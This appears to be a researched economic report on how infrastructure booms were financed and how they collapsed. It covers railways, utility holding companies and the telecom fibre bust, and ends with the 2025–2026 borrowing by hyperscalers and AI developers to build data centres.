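State regulators had supervised the operating companies' prices, but few could control a holding company in another state. Congress closed this gap with the Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935. Holding companies had to register with the Securities and Exchange Commission and get its approval to issue securities. The act also banned more than two layers of holding companies above an operating company, and it made most groups sell any businesses outside a single connected system. Insull's defenders pointed out that holding companies had given small-town utilities engineers and capital they could not have found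 alone. Congress repealed the act in 2005.

### Perez's theory of installation and deployment

In a 2002 book, Carlota Perez argued that such booms are a regular stage in the spread of new technology. She counts five technological revolutions: mechanised cotton from 1771, steam railways from 1829, steel and electricity from 1875, oil and cars from 1908, and microchips from 1971. Each takes 50 to 60 years. In the first half, which she calls installation, financiers pay for new industries and infrastructure, and speculation grows until share prices no longer reflect what the companies can earn. After a crash, governments change the rules, and the companies that make and use the technology take the lead from the financiers. In the second half, which she calls deployment, the technology spreads through the whole economy until its markets fill up and investors with idle money look for the next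 revolution.

Britain in the 1840s fits this account fairly well, with a frenzy about 15 years after the start and decades of wider use after the crash. But Britain had three railway manias. The one in the 1830s was also wildly speculative, and *This time is different* (Odlyzko, 2010) shows that it made money for investors. Another in the 1860s ended badly, when deployment should have been well under way. By the American crash of 1873, 44 years after the 1829 start, railways should have been a mature business. Insull's collapse is harder to place, because 1929 was the crash of the car age and electricity belongs to the revolution before it.

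The law of 1935 does support Perez's view that crashes lead to new rules. Perez can also reply that revolutions overlap and reach different countries at different times. But that flexibility lets the theory fit a crash in almost any decade, so it is more useful for describing how booms end than for predicting when they will end.

### Do bubbles usefully pay for infrastructure?

In Perez's theory, bubbles serve a useful purpose, and others have gone further. Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, has distinguished harmful financial bubbles from industrial ones that leave something behind. Harford sets out the best argument for this view, which is that inventors keep little of the value they create because rivals copy their ideas. The economist William Nordhaus estimated that American innovators kept only 3.7 per cent of the value of their new ideas between 1948 and 2001. If so, sober investors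 will build too little, and a mania that ruins its investors may still leave everyone else better off.

Between the early 1840s and 1850, the number of British railway passengers grew by 180 per cent and their total spending on fares by 109 per cent, so the average passenger paid about a quarter less. Shareholders in effect subsidised the fares. In 1873, though, some of the losses fell on depositors who had never chosen to invest in a railway and on workers who lost their jobs.

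Defenders of the bubble also have to show that it built the right lines. The historian Mark Casson designed a British network with 13,000 miles of line instead of the 20,000 that existed in 1914. It would have given the same service and cost about 25 per cent less to build, a saving of around 15 per cent of a year's GDP. Casson blamed the extra mileage on Parliament's decision to abandon a planning board in 1845. Odlyzko (2016), in *The Early British Railway System, the Casson Counterfactual*, accepts the design but doubts that planners of the time would have produced it. Sir Robert Peel, the prime minister, admired straight lines that bypassed the towns between big cities, and engineers soon considered those lines expensive mistakes.

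Most of the railways would probably have been built without the manias, which mainly brought construction forward. Britain's network roughly quadrupled between 1849 and the early 1920s, even though the mania had left investors wary of ordinary railway shares and companies had to rely more on bonds and preferred shares. The Northern Pacific reached the coast in 1883, ten years after Cooke's failure. Waiting might have avoided the cost of the duplicate lines, but it would not necessarily have made construction cheaper, since building costs per mile in Britain did not fall after the crash.

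The holding companies are the weakest evidence that bubbles can be useful. The operating companies' bonds paid for power stations, but much of the holding companies' debt bought existing shares, including Eaton's for $56 million, and financed no construction. The boom also didn't reach customers who were expensive to serve. Only about one American farm in ten had electricity in 1935, when the federal government began lending money to wire the rest.

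In all three cases the physical assets outlasted the companies that had borrowed to build them, as did the fibre-optic cables of the 1990s. A railway cutting or a power line can remain usable for years until there are enough customers. An AI data centre's building and grid connection can too, but its chips lose much of their value within a few years.

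## The dot-com and telecom crash of 2000 to 2002

American technology shares peaked in March 2000, and internet companies and telecommunications carriers then collapsed. Internet companies, such as online shops, had raised most of their money by selling shares. The carriers, which owned cables and carried calls and data, had borrowed heavily through bonds, bank loans and credit from equipment makers. The two busts overlapped because the carriers were building for traffic they expected the internet companies to create. Shareholders bore most of the losses on internet companies, but the carriers' failure also produced a record wave of corporate defaults.

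### Internet companies and their shareholders

In 1999 and 2000 more than 800 companies sold shares to the American public for the first time. They raised about $130 billion, and the average new share rose by roughly 65 per cent on its first day of trading. Few of the internet companies among them had the income or collateral to borrow much.

Many dot-com companies closed when their money ran out. Pets.com, an online pet shop, sold shares in February 2000, shut in November and returned a few cents a share to shareholders. The online grocer Webvan spent more than $800 million, mostly shareholders' money, before it went bankrupt in 2001. Amazon, by contrast, had about $2 billion of debt, mostly bonds that holders could exchange for shares. It sold €690 million of these bonds a month before the market peaked. Its share price then fell by more than 90 per cent, but most of the bonds did not fall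 due until 2009 and 2010, so Amazon did not have to refinance at the bottom of the market.

The Nasdaq index fell by 78 per cent between March 2000 and October 2002 and did not regain its peak until April 2015. Companies listed there lost about $5 trillion in value, equal to half a year's American output. Most of the people who lost money had bought their shares without borrowing. Loans from brokers peaked at about $280 billion, less than 2 per cent of the value of American shares.

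### Deregulation and the carriers' debts

AT&T ran most of the American telephone system until 1984, when a legal settlement split its local business into seven regional companies. These companies kept their local monopolies, while MCI, Sprint and others competed with AT&T for long-distance calls. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 opened the local markets to competition too. It required the regional companies to connect rivals' calls and lease parts of their networks to rivals. Regional companies that complied could then sell long-distance service.

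Many new carriers formed to take advantage of these rules, and their costs depended on the lease prices that regulators set. *A Report to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce*, a 2004 paper for the business lobby, describes an eight-year battle over the network-sharing rules. In *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications*, Couper, Hejkal and Wolman (2003) trace the boom that began in 1997 to changes in regulation and technology. These changes made market forecasts highly uncertain, and the forecasts turned out to be very wrong.

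A long-distance network costs billions of dollars before it has any customers. AT&T could pay for much of its construction with income from its older business, but the newcomers sold high-yield bonds. Some of these paid no cash interest for the first five years, and the unpaid interest was added to the debt. At 12 per cent, $100 million of such debt grows to $176 million in five years. Borrowing this way was Ponzi finance in Minsky's sense, and it could work only if the network was earning enough by then to satisfy the lenders. InternetNews' *Railroad Shakeout A Precedent For Telecom Companies?* put the industry's total debt at $650 billion.

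Lenders had also become less careful. *Defaults and Returns on High Yield Bonds* (Altman and Bana, 2003) reports that the quality of new high-yield bonds was poor from 1996 to 1998, after several years with few defaults. Defaults started to rise in 1999, about two years before the recession.

### The traffic that never came

Carriers and their investors often said that internet traffic was doubling every three or four months. This was true in 1995 and 1996, when traffic on the main American internet lines grew about a hundredfold, but after that it roughly doubled each year.

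Odlyzko (2010), in *off-topic*, a message to a mailing list for network engineers, traced one version of the claim to an April 1998 US Commerce Department paper. The paper credited UUNET, WorldCom's internet subsidiary, with the estimate that traffic doubled every 100 days. In a later message, Odlyzko explained that UUNET's executives had mostly been talking about capacity, and only on their own network. Officials repeated the claim as a fact about traffic on the whole internet. Odlyzko's *Internet growth* quotes Reed Hundt, a former chairman of the industry's regulator, the Federal Communications Commission, as writing that data traffic doubled every 90 days in 1999.

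Traffic that doubles every 100 days grows about 12.5-fold in a year and almost 25,000-fold in four years, while traffic that doubles every year grows 16-fold in four years. The internet was also a small part of what long-distance networks carried. The table shows demand four years after the end of 1997, calculated from the shares and growth rates that Odlyzko gives for that date in *What caused the telecom crash*.

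| Traffic on US long-distance networks | Share of bandwidth, end of 1997 | Growth per year | Demand four years later, if the total in 1997 was 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice calls | 45% | 10% | 66 |
| Private data lines | 45% | 40% | 173 |
| Internet | 10% | 100% | 160 |
| Total | 100% | | 399 |

Demand therefore grew about fourfold. Odlyzko estimates that the length of fibre in the long-distance networks grew fivefold over the same period. New equipment that sent many colours of light down each fibre raised its capacity 100-fold. Together, the added fibre and new equipment increased potential capacity about 500-fold. If internet traffic had doubled every 100 days, demand would have grown roughly 2,500-fold and the carriers would have built too little.

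### How much fibre, and how much of it carried traffic

In June 2001 Deseret News' *Economy's slump idles 95% of fiber-optic lines* reported that companies around the world had laid 100 million miles of fibre in two years, at a cost of $35 billion. The mileage includes every strand separately, and one cable can hold a hundred or more.

The expansion looks more modest when measured in routes. Hogendorn (2004), in *Excessive(?) Entry of National Telecom Networks, 1990-2001*, examined American carriers' filings and press releases. The national networks reported 104,000 route miles in 1996 and 396,000 in 2001, but the carriers owned only 211,000 miles of the 2001 total. They leased or swapped space on one another's routes for the rest, typically for 20 years. Global Crossing owned none of the 20,000 route miles in its American network.

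Hogendorn concludes that the physical building was not excessive, and that leases and swaps created the ruinous competition. Measured by total miles, the industry grew from the equivalent of four equal-sized national networks in 1996 to about 15 in 2001. Measured by owned miles, it had only eight in 2001. Hogendorn found evidence that small carriers expanded to get ahead of larger ones, but the evidence was weaker for routes they built themselves. His count omits the number of fibres in each trench, which grew faster than the number of trenches. The number of companies trying to sell capacity along a trench mattered more to lenders than who owned it.

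Estimates of how much fibre was idle varied widely because they measured different things. In March 2001 the investment bank Merrill Lynch estimated that American networks were using an average of 3 per cent of their capacity. *Is too much fiber not enough?* (Hardy, 2002) explains that many people took this to mean that 97 per cent of the fibre was dark, whereas Merrill Lynch thought that 35 per cent of it was lit, meaning connected to working equipment. Networks also need spare capacity for busy hours, and historically they had averaged only 15 per cent use. Merrill Lynch's figure for 2002, counted on a broader basis, was 10.7 per cent.

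Equipment makers used such numbers to argue that a shortage was coming. The head of their trade association predicted that some callers would soon pick up the phone and get no dial tone. The shortage never came, and falling prices had already suggested that it wouldn't. *Bandwidth Price Plunge Nearing End?* (Mark, 2002) reported data from the research firm TeleGeography showing that bandwidth prices between major cities in the US and Europe had dropped by about 70 per cent a year for three years. A New York to Los Angeles line that cost $1.8 million a year in 2000 cost less than $150,000 in early 2002.

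If a carrier's prices fall by 70 per cent in a year while its traffic doubles, it loses 40 per cent of its revenue, but its interest bill stays the same. Total US telecom revenue after inflation was 27 per cent higher in 2001 than in 1996, but Hogendorn's index of revenue per route mile fell by two-thirds over those years.

### Lucent, Nortel and vendor financing

Many of the new carriers bought their equipment with loans from the companies that made it, an arrangement called vendor financing. Suppose a supplier sells a carrier $100 million of equipment that cost $60 million to make, and lends the carrier the full price. The supplier reports revenue of $100 million and a gross profit of $40 million, but it has spent $60 million and received no cash. If the carrier later fails and the supplier recovers $17 million, the supplier has to write off $83 million of the loan and has lost $43 million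 overall on a sale it reported as profitable.

Lucent, which AT&T spun off in 1996, was the largest American maker of telephone equipment. According to Treasury & Risk (2002), its treasurer, Martina Hund-Mejean, found that the sales staff had ignored warnings about customers' credit and used loans from Lucent to close deals, so that revenue would keep growing at the double-digit rates investors liked. Lucent used $2.2 billion of cash in the last three months of 2000.

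Lucent's *Annual Report 2002* (2002) shows that the company's promises of loans and guarantees to customers reached $8.1 billion in September 2000, against revenue of $28.9 billion that year. Lucent could generally count a sale as revenue when it delivered the equipment, provided it judged that it could collect or sell the customer's debt, so the losses appeared in later years' accounts. Its Canadian rival Nortel made similar promises, but customers had not yet used most of them when the market began to fall. The table combines Lucent's figures with those in Nortel Networks' *Form 10-K*, an annual report to American regulators, and adds Nortel's loss provisions back to its totals to make the two companies comparable.

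| Company and date | Loans and guarantees promised | Already drawn by customers | Set aside for losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lucent, September 2001 | $5.3bn | $3.0bn | $2.1bn |
| Lucent, September 2002 | $1.3bn | $1.1bn | $1.0bn |
| Nortel, December 2000 | $5.6bn | $1.5bn | $0.4bn |
| Nortel, December 2001 | $3.0bn | $1.4bn | $0.9bn |

Both companies had planned to pass many of these loans on to banks and investors. Nortel did so regularly until 2001, when outside lenders lost interest in telecom debt and the credit ratings of Nortel and its customers fell. The suppliers then had to keep the loans just as they became hard to collect. They could limit their losses by canceling credit that customers had not yet used, and Nortel's unused credit commitments fell from $4.1 billion to $1.6 billion in a year. But this could bankrupt a carrier that depended on the credit. Winstar, which sold high-speed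 internet access to businesses, went bankrupt in April 2001 after Lucent refused to advance more money.

Lucent had also sold some of its customer loans to a separate trust in 2000. The sale kept them off its balance sheet. By September 2002 the trust held about $350 million of loans to five borrowers, all in default. Lucent's insurance subsidiary had insured the loans, with an outside insurer covering losses above the first $90 million. The outside insurer now owed about $300 million.

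Equipment from failed customers was worth little. Nortel had extended $150 million of credit to the carrier NETtel, and the best bid for NETtel's assets after its bankruptcy was $21.4 million, according to eWeek's *Vendor Financing Backfires*. eWeek's *Defaults Still Haunt Lucent* reported that Jato, another failed carrier, gave all its equipment back to Lucent. Lucent had already counted the sales as revenue.

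Vendor financing is legal, but the SEC (2004), the American markets regulator, alleged that Lucent had improperly recorded $1.148 billion of revenue in its 2000 financial year. It said that in at least ten deals, including a $125 million software sale to Winstar, staff had given customers credits or other benefits that they left out of the contract or failed to disclose. Lucent paid a $25 million penalty for failing to cooperate and settled without admitting or denying the charges.

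Lucent's loans to customers directly caused only a small part of its losses. Lucent charged about $2.6 billion against customer financing in 2001 and 2002, while its losses from continuing operations were $26 billion. Revenue in 2002 was 57 per cent below its 2000 level, and Lucent attributed most of the fall in fixed-line sales to spending cuts by large, established carriers. Vendor financing had made growth look healthier than it was, which encouraged Lucent to hire staff and build stock for demand that then disappeared.

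### WorldCom, Global Crossing and the lenders' losses

WorldCom had bought more than 60 companies, including MCI in 1998, and in May 2001 it sold nearly $12 billion of bonds, then a record for an American company. It falsified its accounts by recording part of what it paid to use other carriers' lines as capital expenditure, which spread the cost over many years and turned losses into profits. It admitted to $3.8 billion of misstatements in June 2002, and investigators later put the total at about $11 billion. Its chief executive, Bernard Ebbers, had borrowed against his WorldCom shares, and as their price fell the company lent him about $400 million so that he would not have to sell them.

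In July 2002 WorldCom filed for bankruptcy with debts of about $41 billion, the largest American bankruptcy until Lehman Brothers in 2008. Two months earlier its bonds still had an investment-grade rating. Altman and Bana tested its accounts with a model that predicts bankruptcy. Even after they adjusted for the fraud, its results did not resemble those of a failing company, though they had long been too weak for its rating. They concluded that WorldCom went bankrupt because it had lost its credibility and could no longer refinance its debt. Investors who had paid $40 per $100 of face value for its bonds a few months before the default were left with $12 to $14.

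Global Crossing, founded in 1997 to lay undersea cables, filed for bankruptcy in January 2002 with $12.4 billion of debt. It had also swapped capacity with other carriers, including Qwest, each selling the other the use of some of its fibre. A carrier could book its sale as revenue at once and treat its purchase as a long-term investment, so both companies appeared to grow although little or no cash had changed hands. Qwest later restated its accounts to remove such revenue.

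In 2002 companies defaulted on $96.9 billion of American and Canadian high-yield bonds, or 12.8 per cent of the market by value, compared with an average of about 5 per cent a year since 1971. Telecom and other communications companies accounted for 52 per cent of the total. WorldCom alone accounted for about $30 billion, and the rate would have been 9.3 per cent without it. Europe's high-yield market was newer, and telecom carriers were a much larger part of it. There, 40.5 per cent of the bonds defaulted that year, and carriers had issued more than 90 per cent of those.

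Altman and Bana found that defaulted telecom bonds were worth less than 17 cents on the dollar on average, compared with 25 cents for all the high-yield bonds that defaulted that year. European investors had done even worse at first, recovering an average of 6 cents against 36 in the United States, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Fitch Predicts 10% Default Rate on Euro Junk Bonds* (2001). These were fire-sale prices, since most other carriers were short of cash too. The price of bandwidth was also still falling, so nobody could be confident about what a network would earn.

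### Why the recession was mild

The American recession lasted from March to November 2001. Output fell only about 0.3 per cent from peak to trough, one of the smallest falls since the Second World War, even though the terrorist attacks of 11 September happened during the recession. Employers kept cutting jobs after the recession ended. They cut 2.7 million between early 2001 and August 2003, and total employment did not recover until early 2005. Telecom companies alone cut about 300,000 jobs.

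Business investment fell much further than output. Adjusted for inflation, it was about 9 per cent lower in 2002 than in 2000, and it did not pass its 2000 level until 2005. Spending on computers, communications equipment and software also took about five years to return to its 2000 level, before adjusting for inflation. Lucent put the fall in American fixed-line carriers' capital spending at about 40 per cent. Fibre makers had also overbuilt. According to *Fiber industry still in turmoil* (2004), their factories could make 145 million kilometres a year, while demand was 63.5 million.

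The rest of the economy held up partly because the banks did. Altman and Bana report that telecom bonds made up about half of high-yield defaults in both 2001 and 2002. If holders recovered 17 cents on the dollar, they lost about $70 billion, or less than 1 per cent of a year's output. Mutual funds, insurers and pension funds held most of the bonds. Banks had also lent to carriers, but they had shared large loans among many lenders, and bank loans usually ranked ahead of bonds for repayment. In 2002 defaulted bank loans of all kinds were worth about 52 cents on the dollar. American commercial banks made record profits that year, and no large bank failed.

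The Federal Reserve also acted quickly, cutting its interest rate from 6.5 per cent to 1.75 per cent during 2001 and to 1 per cent by June 2003. Lower rates did little for carriers, which already had too much capacity and debt, but they helped households. The rate on a 30-year mortgage fell from over 8 per cent in 2000 to about 5.5 per cent in 2003, and homeowners refinanced, often borrowing more against rising house prices. Consumer spending kept growing through the recession. Tax cuts and higher government spending helped as well, and the federal budget went from a surplus of more than 2 per cent of GDP in 2000 to a deficit of more than 3 per cent in 2003.

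Low interest rates softened the 2001 recession partly by encouraging households to borrow. American household debt rose from about 70 per cent of GDP in 2000 to almost 100 per cent in 2007, and the recession that followed was far worse. Lenders also contributed, because they stopped checking whether many borrowers could repay. But a central bank that softens one bust by encouraging households to borrow can make the next one more dangerous, so the mild recession of 2001 is only partial evidence that technology busts are harmless.

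American bankruptcy law also limited the harm by resolving debts fairly quickly. WorldCom left bankruptcy in April 2004 as MCI, with its debt cut from $41 billion to less than $6 billion. Its network never closed. The debt reduction hurt competitors that had stayed solvent, because they still had to pay interest and MCI mostly did not. Hogendorn notes that in 1885 the economist Arthur Hadley described the same problem among American railways, where bankrupt lines returned with less debt and the number of competitors stayed the same. Some telecom carriers that had only leased their routes did leave the industry for good.

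### Who ended up with the fibre

Buyers paid a small fraction of what the networks had cost to build. Tyco, an industrial group, had spent more than $2 billion on undersea cables and sold them to the Indian carrier VSNL for $130 million in a deal agreed in 2004. ST Telemedia, a Singaporean company, paid $250 million for 61.5 per cent of Global Crossing in 2003, valuing the whole company at about $400 million. In 2011 Level 3, a rival that had narrowly avoided bankruptcy, bought Global Crossing for about $3 billion including its debt. Verizon, one of the old regional telephone companies, paid about $8.5 billion for MCI in 2006.

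The spare capacity could not help most households at first. Deseret News noted in 2001 that there was too much fibre between cities but a shortage of fast local connections. Telephone and cable companies spent years upgrading local lines, and by 2007 about half of American adults had broadband at home. In 2005 Google advertised a job buying unused fibre. YouTube started the same year, and Netflix began streaming films in 2007.

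Unused fibre kept much of its value because a carrier could start using it later. Hardy quotes an industry analyst who puts the cable's design life at 25 to 30 years. The expensive lasers and receivers sit at the ends of the cable, so an owner could wait for customers before installing them and then buy better equipment than existed in 2000. But some older fibre works poorly with faster equipment, and equipment makers warned in 2002 that laying new cable would be cheaper for carriers than using the old fibre.

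The companies that later used the cables gained more from them than the investors who had paid for them, much as British passengers had gained from cheap railway fares. In August 2024 Lumen, the carrier that now owns the networks of Level 3 and Global Crossing, announced $5 billion of new contracts, largely with technology companies that needed to connect their AI data centres. Some of that work involves laying new cable in conduits that builders left empty in the 1990s.

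## How AI investment moved from company cash to debt

Unlike the telecom carriers of the 1990s, which borrowed before they had customers, the companies that built most of the early AI data centres did not need to borrow, because search advertising, online retail and office software already brought in more cash than they could easily spend. They had long carried less debt relative to their assets than other American companies. Their borrowing rose sharply in the autumn of 2025, and within a year some of them were spending more cash on buildings and chips than their businesses brought in.

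### Who needs the money

The biggest spenders are the hyperscalers, the largest owners of data centres: Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (the parent of Google), Meta and Oracle. They use some of their computing power themselves and rent out the rest. All five had investment-grade credit ratings in March 2026, which means rating agencies thought them unlikely to default. Neoclouds such as CoreWeave are younger companies that borrow heavily to buy AI chips and rent them out. They have no older business to provide income in a bad year, so lenders charge them much higher interest.

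AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which train the models, buy computing power from both. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) notes that neither developer had a public credit rating or could have supported large data-centre loans on its own. Buying from hyperscalers let them benefit from the hyperscalers' credit, because lenders will trust Microsoft to pay rent for 15 years when they would not trust a start-up.

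Van Nieuwerburgh also breaks down the cost of a campus for training AI models. One that draws 200 megawatts, about as much electricity as 150,000 to 200,000 American homes, costs roughly $8.2 billion, of which $2.2 billion is for the building, $0.4 billion for the power connection, and $5.6 billion for chips and other computing equipment. Hyperscalers buy much of the equipment with their own money. Outside lenders concentrate on the building and power supply, often lending 70 to 80 per cent of the cost. At 75 per cent, they would lend about $1.95 billion on this campus. That is less than a quarter of the total cost, but a separate company that owned only the building and its power supply would have leverage of 4.

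### When spending passed cash flow

Operating cash flow is the cash a business brings in after paying its staff, suppliers and taxes. Free cash flow is what remains after capital expenditure, and companies use it to pay dividends, buy back shares or build up reserves. Amazon reports both over twelve months, which evens out the effect of the holiday shopping season. The table's 2023 and 2024 figures come from Amazon's October 2024 results, and the later ones from its latest release, as reprinted in Newsroom America's *Amazon Posts Record 13.9% Operating Margin as AWS Sales Jump 39%* (2026).

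| Twelve months to September | Operating cash flow | Capital expenditure | Free cash flow | Capital expenditure as a share of operating cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $71.7bn | $50.3bn | $21.4bn | 70% |
| 2024 | $112.7bn | $65.0bn | $47.7bn | 58% |
| 2025 | $130.7bn | $115.9bn | $14.8bn | 89% |
| 2026 | $168.3bn | $210.7bn | –$42.4bn | 125% |

Amazon's operating cash flow more than doubled in three years, but its capital expenditure quadrupled. Its twelve-month free cash flow was still $1.2 billion at the end of the first quarter (Amazon, 2026), but it almost certainly turned negative in the second. Capital expenditure in the third quarter was $75.9 billion, according to *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (鲍, 2026), a Chinese account of Amazon's results call. That was about $42 billion more than a year earlier, while twelve-month operating cash flow rose by only $7 billion from the previous quarter.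 Working backwards from free cash flow of –$42.4 billion for the year to September gives roughly –$8 billion for the year to June.

Amazon's profits barely reflected this. Its third-quarter operating margin of 13.9 per cent was its highest ever. Accounting rules spread the cost of equipment over its working life, so a company that pays $100 for chips it expects to last five years reports a cost of $20 a year, even though it has already spent the full $100. Some profits also bring in no cash. In the second quarter, Amazon (2026) reported net income of $62.6 billion, but that included a pre-tax gain of $53.4 billion, mostly on its investments in Anthropic.

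The other hyperscalers were heading the same way. Together the five spent about $150 billion on capital expenditure in 2023, roughly two-fifths of their operating cash flow. In *How Worried Should We Be About AI Debt?*, Stefan Hepp of Chicago Booth puts the figure for 2025 at about $380 billion and expects it to roughly double in 2026. Eufinger and Sakasai (2026) report in *An AI debt wave meets uneven balance-sheet risk* that analysts' forecasts of the group's 2026 spending rose from $296 billion at the start of 2025 to more than $690 billion by mid-May 2026, equal to almost all of the group's operating cash flow.

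That average hid large differences between companies. In May, analysts expected Oracle to spend about twice its operating cash flow and Amazon to spend somewhat more than its own. Alphabet and Meta had a narrow margin left, and only Microsoft had plenty. Alphabet's margin soon disappeared. In all of 2023 it spent $32 billion of its roughly $102 billion in operating cash flow. In the third quarter of 2026 it spent more than $51 billion and burned through more cash, as D'Innocenzio (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*. Alphabet's shares plunged the next day.

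A healthy company can have negative free cash flow. Amazon's cloud business grew by 39 per cent in the year to the third quarter, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that the company could afford its plans, including capital expenditure of $220 billion in 2026 and much more in 2027. Railways and power companies also spent more than they earned for years while they were growing. But a company that does this has to draw on its savings, sell something or raise money from outsiders, who can change their minds. These facts don't show whether AI revenue will eventually cover the spending.

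### From a few bond sales to $680 billion

Hyperscalers started to borrow before their cash ran out, partly to keep paying their shareholders. Eufinger and Sakasai count $20 billion of bonds from the five hyperscalers in 2024 and $109 billion in 2025, about $90 billion of it in the last four months of the year. Hepp counts about $120 billion for 2025, compared with an average of $28 billion a year from 2020 to 2024. Oracle sold $18 billion of bonds in September 2025. Meta sold $30 billion at the end of October and received orders for $125 billion, and Alphabet sold $25 billion in November. In February 2026 Oracle raised another $30 billion, and Alphabet became the first technology company in decades to sell a 100-year bond. The group had issued $152 billion in 2026 by mid-May.

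In 2025 Morgan Stanley projected that debt would supply about $1.15 trillion of the money for data centres from 2025 to 2028, including $800 billion from private credit funds and only $200 billion from corporate bonds. By May 2026 the five hyperscalers had already sold about $260 billion of bonds. Some of that money replaced old debt or paid for other things, but the public bond market had still provided far more of the financing than the bank expected.

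The Federal Reserve's *Financial Stability Report* of 13 November 2026 gives a figure of more than $680 billion for "advanced computing", which covers a wider set of borrowers. The Fed compared it with a full-year figure for 2023, so it most likely covers the first ten months of 2026. It includes public offerings and bonds that companies sell only to large institutions under lighter rules, but not privately negotiated placements, according to EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026). Other counts differ because they cover different debt. One estimate for all AI-related debt issued in 2026 was $599 billion, and estimates for the five hyperscalers' bonds alone ranged from $228 billion to $296 billion.

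The Fed also found that advanced computing accounted for about 31 per cent of the investment-grade debt that American non-financial companies issued in 2026, up from less than 6 per cent in 2023. Investors now held more than $1.1 trillion of public debt for advanced computing. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*, quotes a speech by Fed governor Michael Barr, who expected the balance-sheet debt of the seven largest AI firms (the hyperscalers, Nvidia and Broadcom) to pass $800 billion before the end of the year. These firms had also signed leases, guarantees and purchase contracts that do not count as debt but have a larger nominal value.

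Hepp's breakdown covers loans that the Fed's count misses. His figures are estimates, especially the one for private credit.

| Type of debt | Amount | What the lender mainly relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperscalers' unsecured bonds | about $520bn | the income of the whole company |
| Loans for particular data centres | about $250bn | rent from the tenant |
| Private credit | about $200bn | terms negotiated loan by loan |
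| Asset-backed and infrastructure securities | about $60bn | payments from pools of contracts or buildings |
| Loans to specialist computing companies | about $35bn | chips and other equipment as collateral |

Most hyperscaler bonds run for at least five years and some for decades, so few of these companies would have to refinance much debt if 2027 were a bad year. Hepp notes that project loans are much shorter, so developers have to refinance sooner.

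### Loans from private credit funds

Private credit funds, which lend directly to companies and usually hold the loans until repayment, have quickly become lenders to AI companies. Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026), economists at the BIS, found in *Financing the AI boom* that the funds' outstanding loans to AI-related companies had grown from almost nothing to more than $200 billion, and from less than 1 per cent of their lending to nearly 8 per cent. About a fifth of the funds had made at least one such loan, but AI made up only about 5 per cent of the average fund's lending. If lending to AI companies grew in line with forecasts of data-centre investment, it would reach $300 billion to $600 billion by 2030.

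Aldasoro and colleagues also compared these loans with loans to other borrowers. AI loans were larger, averaging $169 million against $90 million, but their other terms were almost the same. Their average life was 4.7 years against 4.8, and 46 per cent had collateral against 48 per cent. The spread was 6.2 percentage points against 6.1, a gap that remained statistically insignificant after controlling for loan size and borrower type.

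So lenders saw AI companies as average risks, while share investors were paying prices that assumed exceptional growth. Aldasoro and colleagues conclude that either the lenders were underestimating the danger or the shareholders were overestimating future income. Both could also have been partly right. A company with very uncertain growth can deserve a high share price, as in Pastor and Veronesi's model. But lenders should charge such a company a higher spread than a steadier business, and they were not doing so. However, the study's "AI" category also includes companies in "big data" and "cloud tech". Many of those are ordinary software businesses, which may make the average AI loan look safer than a loan for a data centre.

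### Selling shares instead

Companies could sell shares instead of borrowing, but in January 2026 Aldasoro and colleagues considered this unattractive because AI share prices were volatile, investors were willing to buy new shares only for short periods, and new shares dilute existing owners. Hyperscalers can borrow cheaply and have mostly avoided selling shares. A developer without a credit rating has more reason to sell them, especially while investors value the company highly.

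Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 in the largest initial public offering on record. It sold 980 million shares at $83 each, raising about $81 billion, according to the Associated Press in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. The shares closed 17 per cent higher on the first day, which valued the company at about $1.75 trillion, so the shares sold were about 5 per cent of the company. At Van Nieuwerburgh's cost per campus, $81 billion would pay for ten campuses of 200 megawatts. Borrowing that amount at 10 per cent would have cost Anthropic $8.1 billion a year in interest.

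Anthropic's shares had fallen below their offer price within a week, Thomas Terrats wrote in *Fortune* in December. By 4 December they were about 45 per cent above it, according to another *Fortune* article, *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating*. These swings do not change what Anthropic owes, and if the price collapses, the buyers bear the loss, as they did with Pets.com and Webvan. Money from shareholders can also make later borrowing easier, because it absorbs losses before lenders do.

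### How large the boom is

Estimates of the boom's size seem to conflict. Aldasoro and colleagues wrote that AI investment was "not particularly large by historical standards", at about 1 per cent of American GDP. Two months later Van Nieuwerburgh projected 2.8 per cent of GDP a year, a larger share than the United States spent on its railways after the Civil War.

Van Nieuwerburgh forecasts that spending on new American data centres will average 2.8 per cent of GDP a year from 2025 to 2032. This assumes that companies build all the projects they had announced or planned, which could add as much as 200 gigawatts to the roughly 50 gigawatts already running and 36 under construction. At $8.2 billion for each 200 megawatts, the new capacity would cost $8.2 trillion, or a little over $1 trillion a year for eight years. GDP would average about $36 trillion to $37 trillion over the period if it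 grew by 5 per cent a year before inflation. The result depends almost entirely on how much of the 200 gigawatts companies build. The share falls to 1.4 per cent if they finish half, and to 0.5 per cent if they finish only an amount equal to what was under construction.

Aldasoro and colleagues measured actual spending on data centres and on factories for chips and other electronics in the middle of 2025. Spending on data centres alone was about 0.5 per cent of GDP. Total spending had risen about as much as in the American shale-oil boom of the 2010s and half as much as in the computer and software boom of the 1990s. Property investment in Japan in the 1980s and mining investment in Australia in the 2000s each rose more than five times as much as this spending had, relative to GDP.

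| Boom | Period | Investment as a share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| US railways | 1865–1890 | 2.4% a year |
| US electrification | 1905–1925 | 1.1% a year |
| US interstate highways | 1956–1973 | 1.6% a year |
| US telecoms and fibre | 1996–2003 | 0.8% a year |
| AI data centres and electronics factories | mid-2025 | 1% |
| Hyperscalers' capital expenditure, as forecast in May | 2026 | about 2.2% |
| AI data centres, if companies build all they plan | 2025–2032 | 2.8% a year |

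The estimates are therefore compatible, but the lower one is now out of date. Analysts expected hyperscalers to spend $690 billion in 2026, about 2.2 per cent of American GDP. That figure overstates the American boom in that some of the money goes abroad and Amazon's share includes robots and satellites, but it also leaves out spending by neoclouds and other developers. According to 樊, the Fed thinks investment may soon be growing faster than it did in the telecom boom.

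Averages over decades also hide the peaks of past booms. British railway construction reached nearly 7 per cent of GDP in 1847, at the height of the mania, and American railway construction must have been well above 2.4 per cent in its busiest years. However, the $8.2 trillion covers only one set of chips, which make up two-thirds of the cost of an AI campus.

### What lenders charged in the autumn of 2026

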